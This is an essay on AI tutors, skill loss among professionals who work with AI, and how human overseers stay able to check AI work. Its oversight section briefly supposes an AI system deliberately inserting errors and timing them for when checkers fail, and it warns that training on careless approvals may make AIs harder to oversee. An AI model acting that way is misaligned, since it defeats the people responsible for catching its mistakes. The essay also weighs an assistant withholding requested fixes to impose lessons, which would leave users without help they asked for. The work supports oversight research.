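When ChatGPT's study mode launched, it was the ordinary model with extra instructions that OpenAI had written with teachers and other experts. The instructions told it to ask questions, give hints and check what the user had understood. According to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025), the company chose instructions because it could change them quickly, and accepted that the mode would behave inconsistently. It planned to train the behaviour into its main models later. Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't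 give you the answers* (2025) reports that if a student asks for the answer outright, ChatGPT replies that working it out is a better way to learn. But students can turn the mode off at any point in the conversation.

Students using a computer can turn study mode off by pressing Backspace next to the word "Study". OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT* describes two settings that let other people keep it on. Parents can set "Study hours", during which a teenager's new chats start in study mode. Some universities and schools can require the mode, and their students then see no switch for it. Neither setting covers Projects or custom versions of ChatGPT, and Study hours don't apply to existing chats. A student could also use a different chatbot.

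OpenAI tested study mode on more than 300 college students preparing for exams in microeconomics and neuroscience. Some used one of two versions of study mode, while the control group used online resources without AI. According to TechDefused's *OpenAI launches framework to track how AI affects student learning over time*, students with study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* notes that only the microeconomics students did better than with traditional methods. No group used ordinary ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether study mode teaches better than ordinary ChatGPT does.

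After this mixed result, OpenAI argued that exam scores are too narrow a measure, and developed its own measures with the University of Tartu and Stanford to follow students over time. A randomised trial to validate these measures is under way. The Durham commentator is cynical about a company inventing a new measure to show that its product works. That suspicion is reasonable, although research on AI tutors badly needs longer studies. OpenAI could address the suspicion by continuing to publish scores from exams taken without AI alongside the new measures.

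### Weighing the lesson against the fix

When the user hasn't chosen a mode, the assistant has to estimate whether a lesson would be worth the trouble. The considerations are close to Pea's for deciding whether support should fade:

benefit of teaching = (chance the person will want or need the skill × value of what the lesson adds) − cost of teaching now

Here are some invented values for the three users, all converted into minutes:

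| User | Chance of wanting or needing the skill | Value of the lesson if so | Cost now | Benefit of teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.9 | 120 | 15 | +93 |
| Office manager | 0.1 | 60 | 30 | −24 |
| Trainee reviewer | 0.8 | 300 | 20 | +220 |

Teaching the manager has a large downside because other people are waiting for the averages. The trainee's lesson is worth the most because colleagues can later spend hours finding an error that a reviewer missed. Most of those 300 minutes are therefore other people's time, which matters for who should decide whether the assistant teaches.

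The value of a lesson is the least certain number in the table, because many of the trials of AI tutors found small effects or none. But for the student, a lesson would still be worth slightly more than its cost if it achieved only a seventh of what the table assumes, so the decision doesn't depend on a precise estimate.

The assistant usually doesn't know which row it is in. Suppose that 60% of the people who send this message are like the manager, 30% are like the student and 10% are like the trainee. If the assistant taught all of them, the average benefit would be:

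0.6 × (−24) + 0.3 × 93 + 0.1 × 220 = 35.5 minutes

Just fixing the code for everyone scores 0, so on these numbers the assistant should give everyone a lesson, even though most would be worse off.

### The case against unrequested lessons

That majority could fairly object that an adult who asks for a fix has already decided how to spend the next half hour, and knows far more about that decision than the assistant does. The manager may have tried for an hour before asking, or may be learning Spanish this year and have no interest in Python. Nobody can learn everything, and most work depends on other people's skills. A mechanic who refused to return a car until its owner understood the gearbox would rightly lose customers.

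The objection is stronger for a widely used assistant than for a teacher, because an opinion about which skills are worth having then affects hundreds of millions of people instead of one class. The claim that users will be grateful later is also hard to disprove, so an assistant could use it to justify withholding almost anything. The more capable the assistant is, the more people lose when it withholds help.

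This is a good argument against teaching people without asking them, but the assistant could ask whether the user wants it to fix the loop or help them find the mistake. In the example, if everyone answered accurately, the assistant would teach only the student and the trainee. The average benefit would then be 0.3 × 93 + 0.1 × 220 = 49.9 minutes, less the few seconds it takes to answer. This is better than teaching everyone, and the manager would get the loop fixed.

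People would quickly tire of being asked whether they want to learn or just have the task done, so the assistant should remember their answer where it can, along with the subject it applied to. A student who wants to learn Python may be happy for the assistant to format a bibliography. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's new guidance tells the model not to overgeneralise from a user's history.

Sometimes a school or employer has already decided whether the assistant should teach. In OpenAI's hierarchy of instructions, an application developer's instructions outrank those of its users, so a school's tutoring app can withhold answers even when a pupil asks for them. The autonomy objection is weaker here because the trainee accepted a job that involves learning to review code, and other people will face the consequences if the trainee can't do it. But the employer should limit the setting to training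 exercises, because if a fault takes down the company's website at three in the morning, the trainee needs the fix as much as the manager did.

### When people abandon their own choice

Asking users whether they want to be taught or to have the task done works only if they stick to their answer. A student may choose study mode on Sunday afternoon, then turn it off on Wednesday night because the assignment is due at midnight.

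The student may have less time now than on Sunday, so giving up 15 minutes for the lesson may be as big a sacrifice as giving up 60 would have been then. The student may also now care less about anything that happens after midnight. Economists call this tendency to give extra weight to the present "present bias", and represent it by multiplying every later benefit by a number below 1.

| Student's view of the lesson | Expected value later | Cost now | Choice |
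|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday afternoon | 108 | 15 | Learn |
| Wednesday, with less time | 108 | 60 | Learn |
| Wednesday, with less time and later benefits halved | 54 | 60 | Ask for the answer |

In this example, the deadline alone would not have changed the student's mind. The student gives up the lesson because of present bias, and the preference it creates will be gone by Thursday, when the exam starts. If the lesson had taken the equivalent of 120 minutes, asking for the answer would have been right even without present bias, but the assistant would have seen the same request.

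The case of the Tennessee student who demanded the answer from Khanmigo suggests this is a real problem, but that trial didn't measure how many people choose a learning mode and then leave it.

Users could decide in advance how hard it should be to leave teaching mode. On Sunday the student might agree to write down one guess before seeing any answer, or to wait five minutes. The assistant would then be enforcing the student's own decision, which is much easier to defend than imposing a lesson nobody requested. A single reminder, as in study mode, is probably right for a student who hasn't agreed to anything like this. For younger students, a parent or teacher can control the setting.

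### What companies have reason to build

A company that improves its assistant by watching what users like may not notice whether they learn. OpenAI cut GPT-5.2's thinking time on its standard setting in January 2026 because it had observed that "users prefer faster responses", according to its *Model Release Notes*. This is sensible for most requests, and someone who just wants working code would find a tutor's question a delay. Training that rewards each reply for being immediately helpful, as Macina and colleagues described, also pushes models toward answering right away instead of teaching.

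Students can be more satisfied without learning more. In the 57-student comparison of two course sections, exam scores were similar, but UMass Amherst reports that the section allowed to use AI was consistently more satisfied. A company that saw only the satisfaction figures might conclude that those students had learned more.

Companies can train models on more than users' ratings. For example, Claude ranks possible replies by how well they fit Anthropic's constitution, and Anthropic can use those rankings to train later models. This lets a company reward replies that users might not like at first, but Claude ranks them before anyone has had a chance to learn from them.

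In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI also commits to putting users' benefit ahead of revenue or time on site that does them no good. Some of its changes fit that commitment. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, OpenAI reduced teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…" in March 2026 and made the version of GPT-6 for free users less flattering in October. But readers can't see a missed chance to learn in a conversation the way they can see flattery.

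Competition may not help either. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI gave developers wide freedom because it trusted that those who restrict users too much would be "less competitive". A tutor that withholds answers restricts students on purpose, and they can switch to a chatbot that gives answers. Schools could counteract this because they buy software for reasons other than students' immediate satisfaction. But to reward tutors that teach, they would have to compare products by how well students do without the AI, since usage and satisfaction figures would favour the product that gives answers.

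## What happens to professionals' skills when AI does part of their work?

A school can buy software that makes pupils do the work themselves, but most employers buy AI to get the work done. Their staff may then be less able to do the job without it. Newcomers may never learn a skill because the AI does the tasks that would have taught it. Experienced workers may lose a skill through lack of practice, which researchers call deskilling.

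As with AI tutors, the fair comparison is with how well the same person would work alone if they had never used AI. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines deskilling this way. Here are some invented numbers for two people who look for faults in code:

| Faults found out of 100, without AI | A year ago | Now, after using AI | Now, if they had never used AI | Effect of AI |
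|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced reviewer | 80 | 70 | 78 | −8 |
| Trainee | 20 | 40 | 60 | −20 |

AI has done more harm to the trainee's skill than to the reviewer's, although the trainee's score doubled. An employer who compared each person's score with their own from a year ago would congratulate the trainee and worry about the reviewer instead.

Professionals who lose a skill and trainees who never learned it also need different remedies. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which discusses medical training, describes deskilling as the easiest of these problems to notice and, in principle, to fix, because the person only has to resume the practice that AI displaced. A trainee who never learned the skill needs to be taught it.

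### Learning a new skill with AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether programmers learn less from a task when AI helps them. Fifty-two programmers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Trio lets a program do several things at once, such as printing a message every second while other functions run. Everyone had instructions and web search. A randomly chosen half also had a GPT-4o chatbot that could see their code and write a complete solution.

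Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without using AI. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Study*, those who had used AI earlier averaged 50% and the others 67%. Shen and Tamkin report a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations, so the average programmer who had used AI would score below about 77% of those who hadn't. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 1% of the time.

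The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .391). Four people without AI ran out of time on the second program, while everyone with AI finished, so the difference would probably have been larger without a time limit.

The gap in quiz scores was widest on debugging, or finding and explaining errors in code. A likely reason is that people without AI ran into more errors, a median of three compared with one for people with AI, and some of these errors taught them about Trio. For example, if a programmer leaves out the keyword `await` when calling certain functions, the function never runs and Python prints a warning. To get rid of the warning, the programmer has to find out what `await` does, and the quiz tested that kind of knowledge. Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare question types, so this comparison is weaker evidence than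 the overall result.

They also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they had used the chatbot:

| How people used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
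| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. As in the student trials, people chose how to use the chatbot, so this result doesn't show that anyone can avoid harm by asking for explanations. A good programmer may ask only about concepts because they can write the code themselves. The people who kept asking the chatbot to fix their code were also the slowest, so they may have asked because they were already lost. With two to seven people in each row, one unusually strong or weak programmer could change an average a great deal.

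### How typical was the experiment?

The software engineer Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, accepts that people learn less when they hand a task to AI, but doubts that the experiment shows much about how AI affects speed. Half of the AI group retyped at least some of the chatbot's code instead of pasting it. Goedecke calculates that without those people, the AI group was 25% faster. That figure needs some caution, because excluding people based on their behavior undoes the random assignment. Those who retyped code scored about the same on the quiz as those who pasted it, so retyping did not help them learn.

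Goedecke also points out that programmers are paid to deliver working software, and that faster work could make up for learning less per task. Someone who learns 75% as much from each task but finishes a third more tasks learns the same amount overall (0.75 × 1.33 ≈ 1). This holds only if the extra tasks teach something new, and Goedecke suspects that nothing really replaces working through code by hand.

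GPT-4o was already an old model at the time, and programmers now often use agents that write and test whole programs. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to cause a larger loss, because writing a question at least requires people to think about the task. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* gives this some indirect support, since people solving logic puzzles asked for AI help more often when each request cost them less.

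The participants also had little reason to learn Trio. They received a flat $150, were told to work as fast as possible, and would probably never need the library again. An employee who had to maintain the program next month might have read the chatbot's code more carefully. Although InfoQ calls the participants mostly junior engineers, more than half had been coding for at least seven years. They were learning one new tool rather than learning to program. The experiment is good evidence that AI can stop people learning from a task, but an hour with a new library can't show how well a trainee will program after three years of using AI.

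### Did doctors lose skill in Poland?

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist looks through the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The usual measure of an endoscopist's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. AI systems can mark suspicious growths on the screen as the camera passes them.

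Four Polish centres introduced such a system at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists averaged almost 28 years' experience.

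| Period and use of AI | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall of 6 percentage points in unassisted examinations has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But this observational study did not randomly assign endoscopists to work with AI, and other things changed that winter.

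Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study almost doubled. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the endoscopists may have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had been referred, or how long the endoscopists had spent looking.

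The last row of the table could also reflect a change in patients. In randomised trials, AI raises the detection rate by about 8 percentage points on average. If only unassisted skill had fallen in Poland, examinations with AI should have found adenomas at least as often as before. They found slightly fewer, though that difference could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that trials overstate AI's benefit because the endoscopists it is compared with have already lost some of their skill.

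Much of the fall came from the five female endoscopists, whose detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the fourteen men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. Rates also fell most at the centres where they had been highest at the start, as one would expect if those centres' autumn rates had been high by chance.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also argues that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with two other measures, the number of adenomas per examination and the number of advanced adenomas, because neither fell significantly. This objection is weaker. The number per examination fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Advanced adenomas were equally common in both periods, but there were only about 90 in total, too few to detect a modest change.

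Even if AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong name for it. Endoscopists with decades of experience are unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues think that endoscopists who are used to AI may become less motivated and focused when it is off. That would still harm patients, but an endoscopist could recover from it much faster than from forgetting.

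### Later studies of colonoscopy

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost access to it. The researchers recorded how often each endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory test.

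| Examinations with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group had clearly gained or lost skill once the AI was gone. The experienced endoscopists probably didn't lose as much skill as those in the Polish study, though the two studies counted different things. However, AI had not helped the experienced endoscopists find more polyps, so they may never have come to rely on it. AI did help the less experienced ones, but three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations after it was gone. Over a year also passed between their first and last phases, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss.

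Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish endoscopists did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect fades after AI is removed. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), counts against this explanation. The hospital used AI in half its examination rooms for three years, yet detection in the other rooms did not decline. However, the study covered only one hospital, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes that developers of the AI were among the researchers.

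*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI in only one study, the Polish one. Given the Norwegian and Japanese results, that study is a good reason to keep measuring how well doctors perform without AI, but it does not establish that using AI makes their unaided performance worse.

### What pilots forget

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and took away different parts of the automation.

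The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, although only two ever practised with all the relevant automation off. They had much more trouble with the thinking that flying requires. Without the navigation computer, seven misjudged where to break off an approach to the runway, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot made no significant navigation errors.

The researchers also made instruments fail and disabled the system that warns of failures. The pilots found it easier to notice a fault than to work out which instrument was wrong. When the altimeter began to lag, all 16 said aloud that something was wrong, but only 11 compared it with another altimeter, and 12 followed the faulty one until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude.

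Casner and colleagues asked the pilots every couple of minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Perhaps pilots keep these skills by following what the automation is doing, and lose them if they think about something else. Some people may also just be less attentive, with or without automation.

Nobody had tested these pilots earlier in their careers, so the experiment can't show how much skill they had lost. But Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 study that measured loss in pilots who trained until they were proficient and then stopped flying for four months. Those pilots kept most of their hand control, but their memory for procedures and their ability to recognise abnormal situations got significantly worse.

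But hand control fades too. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, followed the correct path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. In *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), Gillen had 30 airline pilots fly basic manoeuvres on instruments alone, and they performed below the standard for an airline pilot's licence. Casner and colleagues counted only large deviations, so they may have missed smaller declines in their pilots' hand control.

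Resuming practice is therefore sensible, but the kind of practice matters. The pilots who said they had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others in the simulated failures. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures.

### Why better automation can need better operators

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why this problem gets worse as machines improve. The paper is about chemical plants and similar processes, where a computer does the routine work and a person watches it and takes over in an emergency.

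An operator's skill depends on practice, and the computer has taken most of that practice away. But the operator still has to take over in emergencies, when the process behaves strangely, and this requires more skill than the routine work did. An operator who steps in once a week gets about 50 chances to practice a year. If engineers make the system a hundred times more reliable, the same operator gets one every two years. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

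Watching the computer is no easier. People can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. And if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people do, the operator has what Bainbridge called "an impossible task", since they may have no way of telling which of its decisions are wrong.

The argument applies to never acquiring a skill as well as to losing one. Bainbridge noted that the operators of the time still used what they had learned from running their plants by hand before automation, but their successors would not have that experience. The Polish endoscopists likewise learned to find adenomas long before they had AI, so their results can't show what happens to someone who trains with AI from the start.

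### Which skills can people safely give up?

Pea's case for support that never fades applies to professionals too. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* points out that a person and an AI together can be more capable even if the person alone becomes less so. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an endoscopist's detection rate rises by 3 percentage points with AI on, but falls 6 points below its original level when the AI is off. If the AI is off for one examination in a hundred, the average detection rate is still 2.9 points higher than it was before AI.

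Someone who checks a tool's work still needs enough skill to notice when an answer is wrong. A person with a calculator can forget how to do long multiplication, as long as they can still estimate. If they mistype 48 × 52 as 4.8 × 52 and get 249.6, they need to see that the answer should be about 2,500.

Colonoscopy has no such shortcut. When the AI misses an adenoma, it marks nothing on the screen, so only someone who can find adenomas unaided will notice the miss. An endoscopist who checks the AI therefore needs almost all of the skill needed to work without it.

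Programming is somewhere in between. Shen and Tamkin argue that people who oversee AI-written code need to be able to read it, debug it and understand the ideas behind it, but have less need to remember the exact syntax. Their AI group did worst on debugging, one of the most important skills for overseeing code. Casner's pilots also had the most trouble with a skill they would need to catch a failure.

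Giving up a skill may also be safer for someone who has already learned from practising it. An experienced programmer who stops writing routine code has already made thousands of mistakes and learned to recognise them. Even if an employer will never need a trainee to write such code by hand, a trainee who never does so may not make the mistakes that would have taught them to debug.

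## How can the people who oversee AI stay skilled enough to check it?

Many plans for using AI safely depend on overseers, the people responsible for checking an AI system's work and stepping in when it is wrong. An employer may give the job of checking an AI system's code to a programmer who never learned to debug. The plans also depend on whether overseers can still find errors after years of working with a system that rarely makes any.

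### What an overseer must be able to do

Suppose an AI agent uses hospital records to build a program that predicts which patients will return within a month. The agent reports that the program made correct predictions for 94% of the patients in a test. But some of those patients, along with their outcomes, were also in the data the program learned from. This common mistake is called leakage, and it means the program may do much worse with new patients.

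To catch repeated patients, an overseer has to know they are a problem and be able to see the data as well as the report. The overseer also needs the authority to hold up the project, enough rest to concentrate, and a reason to care. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar list from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues: the power to intervene, the knowledge to recognise a risk, self-control and the right intentions. On that account, an overseer who lacks any one of these is ineffective.

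How much an overseer needs to know depends on their role. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three roles: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and judging when to trust it well enough that the person and the AI together do better than either alone. An analyst could be good at spotting leakage but unable to do the whole analysis by hand if the agent broke down.

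Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, define verification capacity as the ability to detect a given kind of error without the automated checker. Someone who would spot leakage might still miss an unsuitable statistical test. Someone who notices leakage only when software flags it has no verification capacity for leakage.

### What European law requires

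The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include some used in hiring, education and policing. Under *Article 14*, which covers the design of these systems, overseers must be able to notice unexpected behaviour, interpret the output correctly, overrule the system and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. *Article 26* requires organisations that use the systems to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority".

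Neither article specifies how overseers should stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how anyone should test their competence. An employer could appoint an experienced analyst and never find out that, three years later, the analyst no longer notices leakage. The Act's separate duty to support staff's "AI literacy" does not solve this problem. *AI literacy*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that employers don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

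Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. Employers therefore have some time to work out how to keep overseers competent.

### Why a better checker can leave people less skilled

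Gan and Gan describe how skill changes from one period to the next:

future capacity = surviving capacity + newly effective practice and training

For example, a team with 100 units of skill that loses 15% each period needs to gain 15 units to stay where it is. If practice and training add only 6 units each period, the team's skill falls toward 40 units, where the 15% loss is also 6 units.

Practice costs money because people work more slowly without AI, so the employer has to decide how much is worth paying for. In the model, an automated checker examines the same work as the people do, and both contribute evidence about whether it contains an error:

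share of errors caught = Φ(√(0.25 + skill + checker) − 1.645)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x*. The 0.25 is what people without special training contribute, and the 1.645 comes from allowing reviewers to reject 5% of correct work by mistake. The checker counts for 2.25 if it is weak, 16 if it is strong and 0 if it has failed. These values are illustrative, but they show how much one more unit of skill achieves:

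| Automated checker | Errors caught with 2 units of skill | With 3 units | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 44.2% | 56.3% | 12.0 points |
| Weak | 68.3% | 75.8% | 7.5 points |
| Strong | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.1 points |

While a strong checker is working, the extra unit catches about one more error in a thousand. An employer who expects the checker to fail rarely will therefore cut back on practice, even though the same unit would catch 120 more errors in a thousand if the checker failed.

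Gan and Gan simulated employers who choose the cheapest policy over the long run, counting the harm from missed errors. Each had a checker that had been working for a long time and then failed:

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Units of skill | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
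| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

When the strong checker fails, the staff are at first not much better at catching errors than people with no special training, who would catch about 13% of them. Most of the gap closes within ten periods because the employer starts training people immediately.

These employers know that skills fade, and they bear the full cost of every error. On average over the long run, they miss 8.8% of errors with the strong checker, compared with 15.0% with the weak one. When the checker fails, however, they miss 41.3% with the strong one and 23.0% with the weak one. For an online shop, the better average is probably worth the larger losses during failures. A regulator might require a hospital or a power station to catch at least half of all errors whenever the checker fails. In the simulation, this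 requirement raises costs by about 15% with the strong checker and adds nothing with the others.

An employer who doesn't pay for all the harm has less reason to keep people in practice. With the intermediate checker, people whose employer pays for 30% of the harm catch 23% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50% when the employer pays for all of it.

In an emergency, reviewers can also reject anything that looks slightly suspicious. If they reject 20% of correct work instead of 5%, the staff who had the strong checker catch 50.6% of errors at the start of the failure instead of 21.5%. Rejecting that much correct work may be tolerable for a few days, but few organisations could do it for long.

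### How large a reserve of skill to keep

A promise to retrain people after the checker fails doesn't help with the work they have to check before the training takes effect. In Gan and Gan's example, a team needs 1 unit of skill, loses 10% each period, and gets no benefit from new training until four periods after the failure. It therefore has to get through four rounds of decisions with the skill it already has:

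| Round of decisions | Team that starts with 1 unit | Team that starts with 1.372 units |
|---|---|---|
| When the checker fails | 1.000 | 1.372 |
| One period later | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| Two periods later | 0.810 | 1.111 |
| Three periods later | 0.729 | 1.000 |

The team makes its first decisions before losing any skill, so only three losses count:

starting skill × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 1, so starting skill = 1 ÷ 0.729 ≈ 1.372

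Under the same detection formula, a team that starts with just enough skill to catch 90% of errors would catch only about 81% by the fourth round. To catch at least 90% in every round, it would have to start at about 96%. If skill faded by 20% each period, the team would need to start with almost twice the required skill (1 ÷ 0.8³ ≈ 1.95).

The team can keep a smaller reserve if trainees are due to finish soon, if checking by hand during the failure keeps people in practice, or if outside experts can arrive quickly. It needs no reserve if the organisation can safely suspend the service.

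### What the model assumes

In the model, people know which kind of error they are looking for and notice when the checker has failed. Errors are equally common whether or not the checker is working, and evidence from people and from the checker simply adds up. The result about better checkers depends heavily on that last assumption. For example, a tool that points to a suspicious line of code but leaves an expert to judge whether it is a fault could make expertise more valuable. The result can also fail when the checker is weak and reviewers are allowed to reject almost no correct work.

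The studies of colonoscopy and flying are consistent with the model but don't test it. Gan and Gan suggest testing it by introducing a checker to different teams in a random order, recording how much they practise, and assessing them without the checker. Until someone does this, the model is a good explanation of how a sensible employer could end up with weak overseers, but it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

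The model leaves out two more worrying situations. A checker may fail without anyone noticing, so people keep trusting it and nobody starts retraining. Gan and Gan therefore recommend regularly scoring the checker on new cases with known answers. An AI system might also introduce errors deliberately. A low average miss rate would then offer little protection, because the system could wait until the checker had failed and the staff with the least practice were missing 78.5% of errors.

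### Keeping overseers in practice

Some professions already require a minimum amount of practice. US federal regulations (eCFR) require operators of nuclear power reactors to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep their active status. Gan and Gan add that operators who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they resume. Every year, all operators also take a test and rehearse specified emergencies, in a simulator if necessary. These details could change because the US nuclear regulator is revising its rules on operators' licences (NRC, 2026). The final version is expected on 31 March 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

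US airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. Compliance is easy to check, but it is poor evidence that a pilot could identify a faulty altimeter. In 2013, the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the regulator was poorly equipped to determine how often pilots did this.

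An employer could adapt the reactor rules by requiring overseers to complete a minimum number of reviews without AI, take a regular test without it, and work under supervision if they fall behind. Gan and Gan would base the minimum on how many errors people need to catch, not on hours, which is sensible because two analysts may need very different amounts of practice to reach the same standard.

Routine reviews may not give overseers enough practice, because an overseer could do hundreds without meeting a serious error. A simulator can present several such errors in an afternoon. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 meta-analysis in which medical simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. But simulated cases may be less varied than real ones, and the airline pilots who had practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better in unfamiliar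 failures.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose ways to build practice into ordinary work, for example by having overseers record their own judgement before they see the AI's recommendation. An analyst would write down any problems with the hospital data, then open the AI's review and compare. This takes longer than reading the review first, but the analyst gets practice while doing useful work, and the employer gets a record of what the analyst found unaided.

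Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting known errors in the AI's output to see whether overseers catch them. An overseer who misses them might need a break, a different task or more training. The employer has to plant errors among correct work and count false alarms too, because someone who rejects everything will catch every error. Suppose two reviewers each check 100 faulty reports and 100 correct ones:

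| | Faulty reports rejected | Correct reports rejected | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 90 | 50 | 1.28 |
| Reviewer B | 60 | 5 | 1.90 |

Sensitivity measures how well a reviewer can tell faulty work from correct work:

sensitivity = z(share of faulty work rejected) − z(share of correct work rejected)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(5%) is −1.64. Reviewer A catches more errors only by rejecting far more reports overall, and reviewer B is better at telling flawed reports from sound ones. In Gan and Gan's example, a test of this size has a standard error of about 0.25, so it can reveal a serious shortfall but not a slight decline since the last test. It also measures only how well a reviewer catches the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

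Job rotation can reduce boredom, but whether it preserves skill depends on whether overseers spend some of their time reviewing without AI. Moving from checking one AI agent to checking another adds variety but doesn't give them that practice.

None of this will help much if the job rewards people for approving work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dropping targets for how much work overseers approve, and choosing overseers who don't benefit from an approval. The job also has to be possible. Faas and colleagues gave small groups of experts 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating. Some preferred to concentrate on borderline marks or the AI's known weaknesses, but that requires knowing where the AI tends to go wrong.

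If a developer treats every approval, even a careless one, as a sign of good work, training may reward plans that are easy to skim and sound confident. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this could make the next version of the AI harder to oversee.

One objection to all these measures is that people will learn when to trust AI agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise a long series of actions. Overseers may also lack the feedback they need to adapt. Someone who follows a bad search result usually finds out, but an analyst who approves a report with leaked data may never find out about the leak.

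Most of these proposals come from research on other kinds of automation, and nobody has compared them among people overseeing AI for several years. Planted errors are a good place to start, because they would also show whether the other measures are working.

### Can an AI tutor train overseers?

An AI tutor could produce far more practice cases than a company's own experts have time to write. It could take a sound analysis of hospital records, copy some patients into both halves of the data, and ask a trainee to approve or reject the report. The tutor would have the right answer because it had planted the error. If the trainee approved the report, the tutor could ask how many different patients there were, and give a vaguer hint next time. An experienced overseer could skip the hints and get subtler errors.

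Trials of AI tutors have mostly tested school and university subjects, so there is no direct evidence that tutors can train people to catch an AI system's errors. Low use spoiled several of those trials, but employers could avoid this problem by paying overseers to practise and setting aside time for it.

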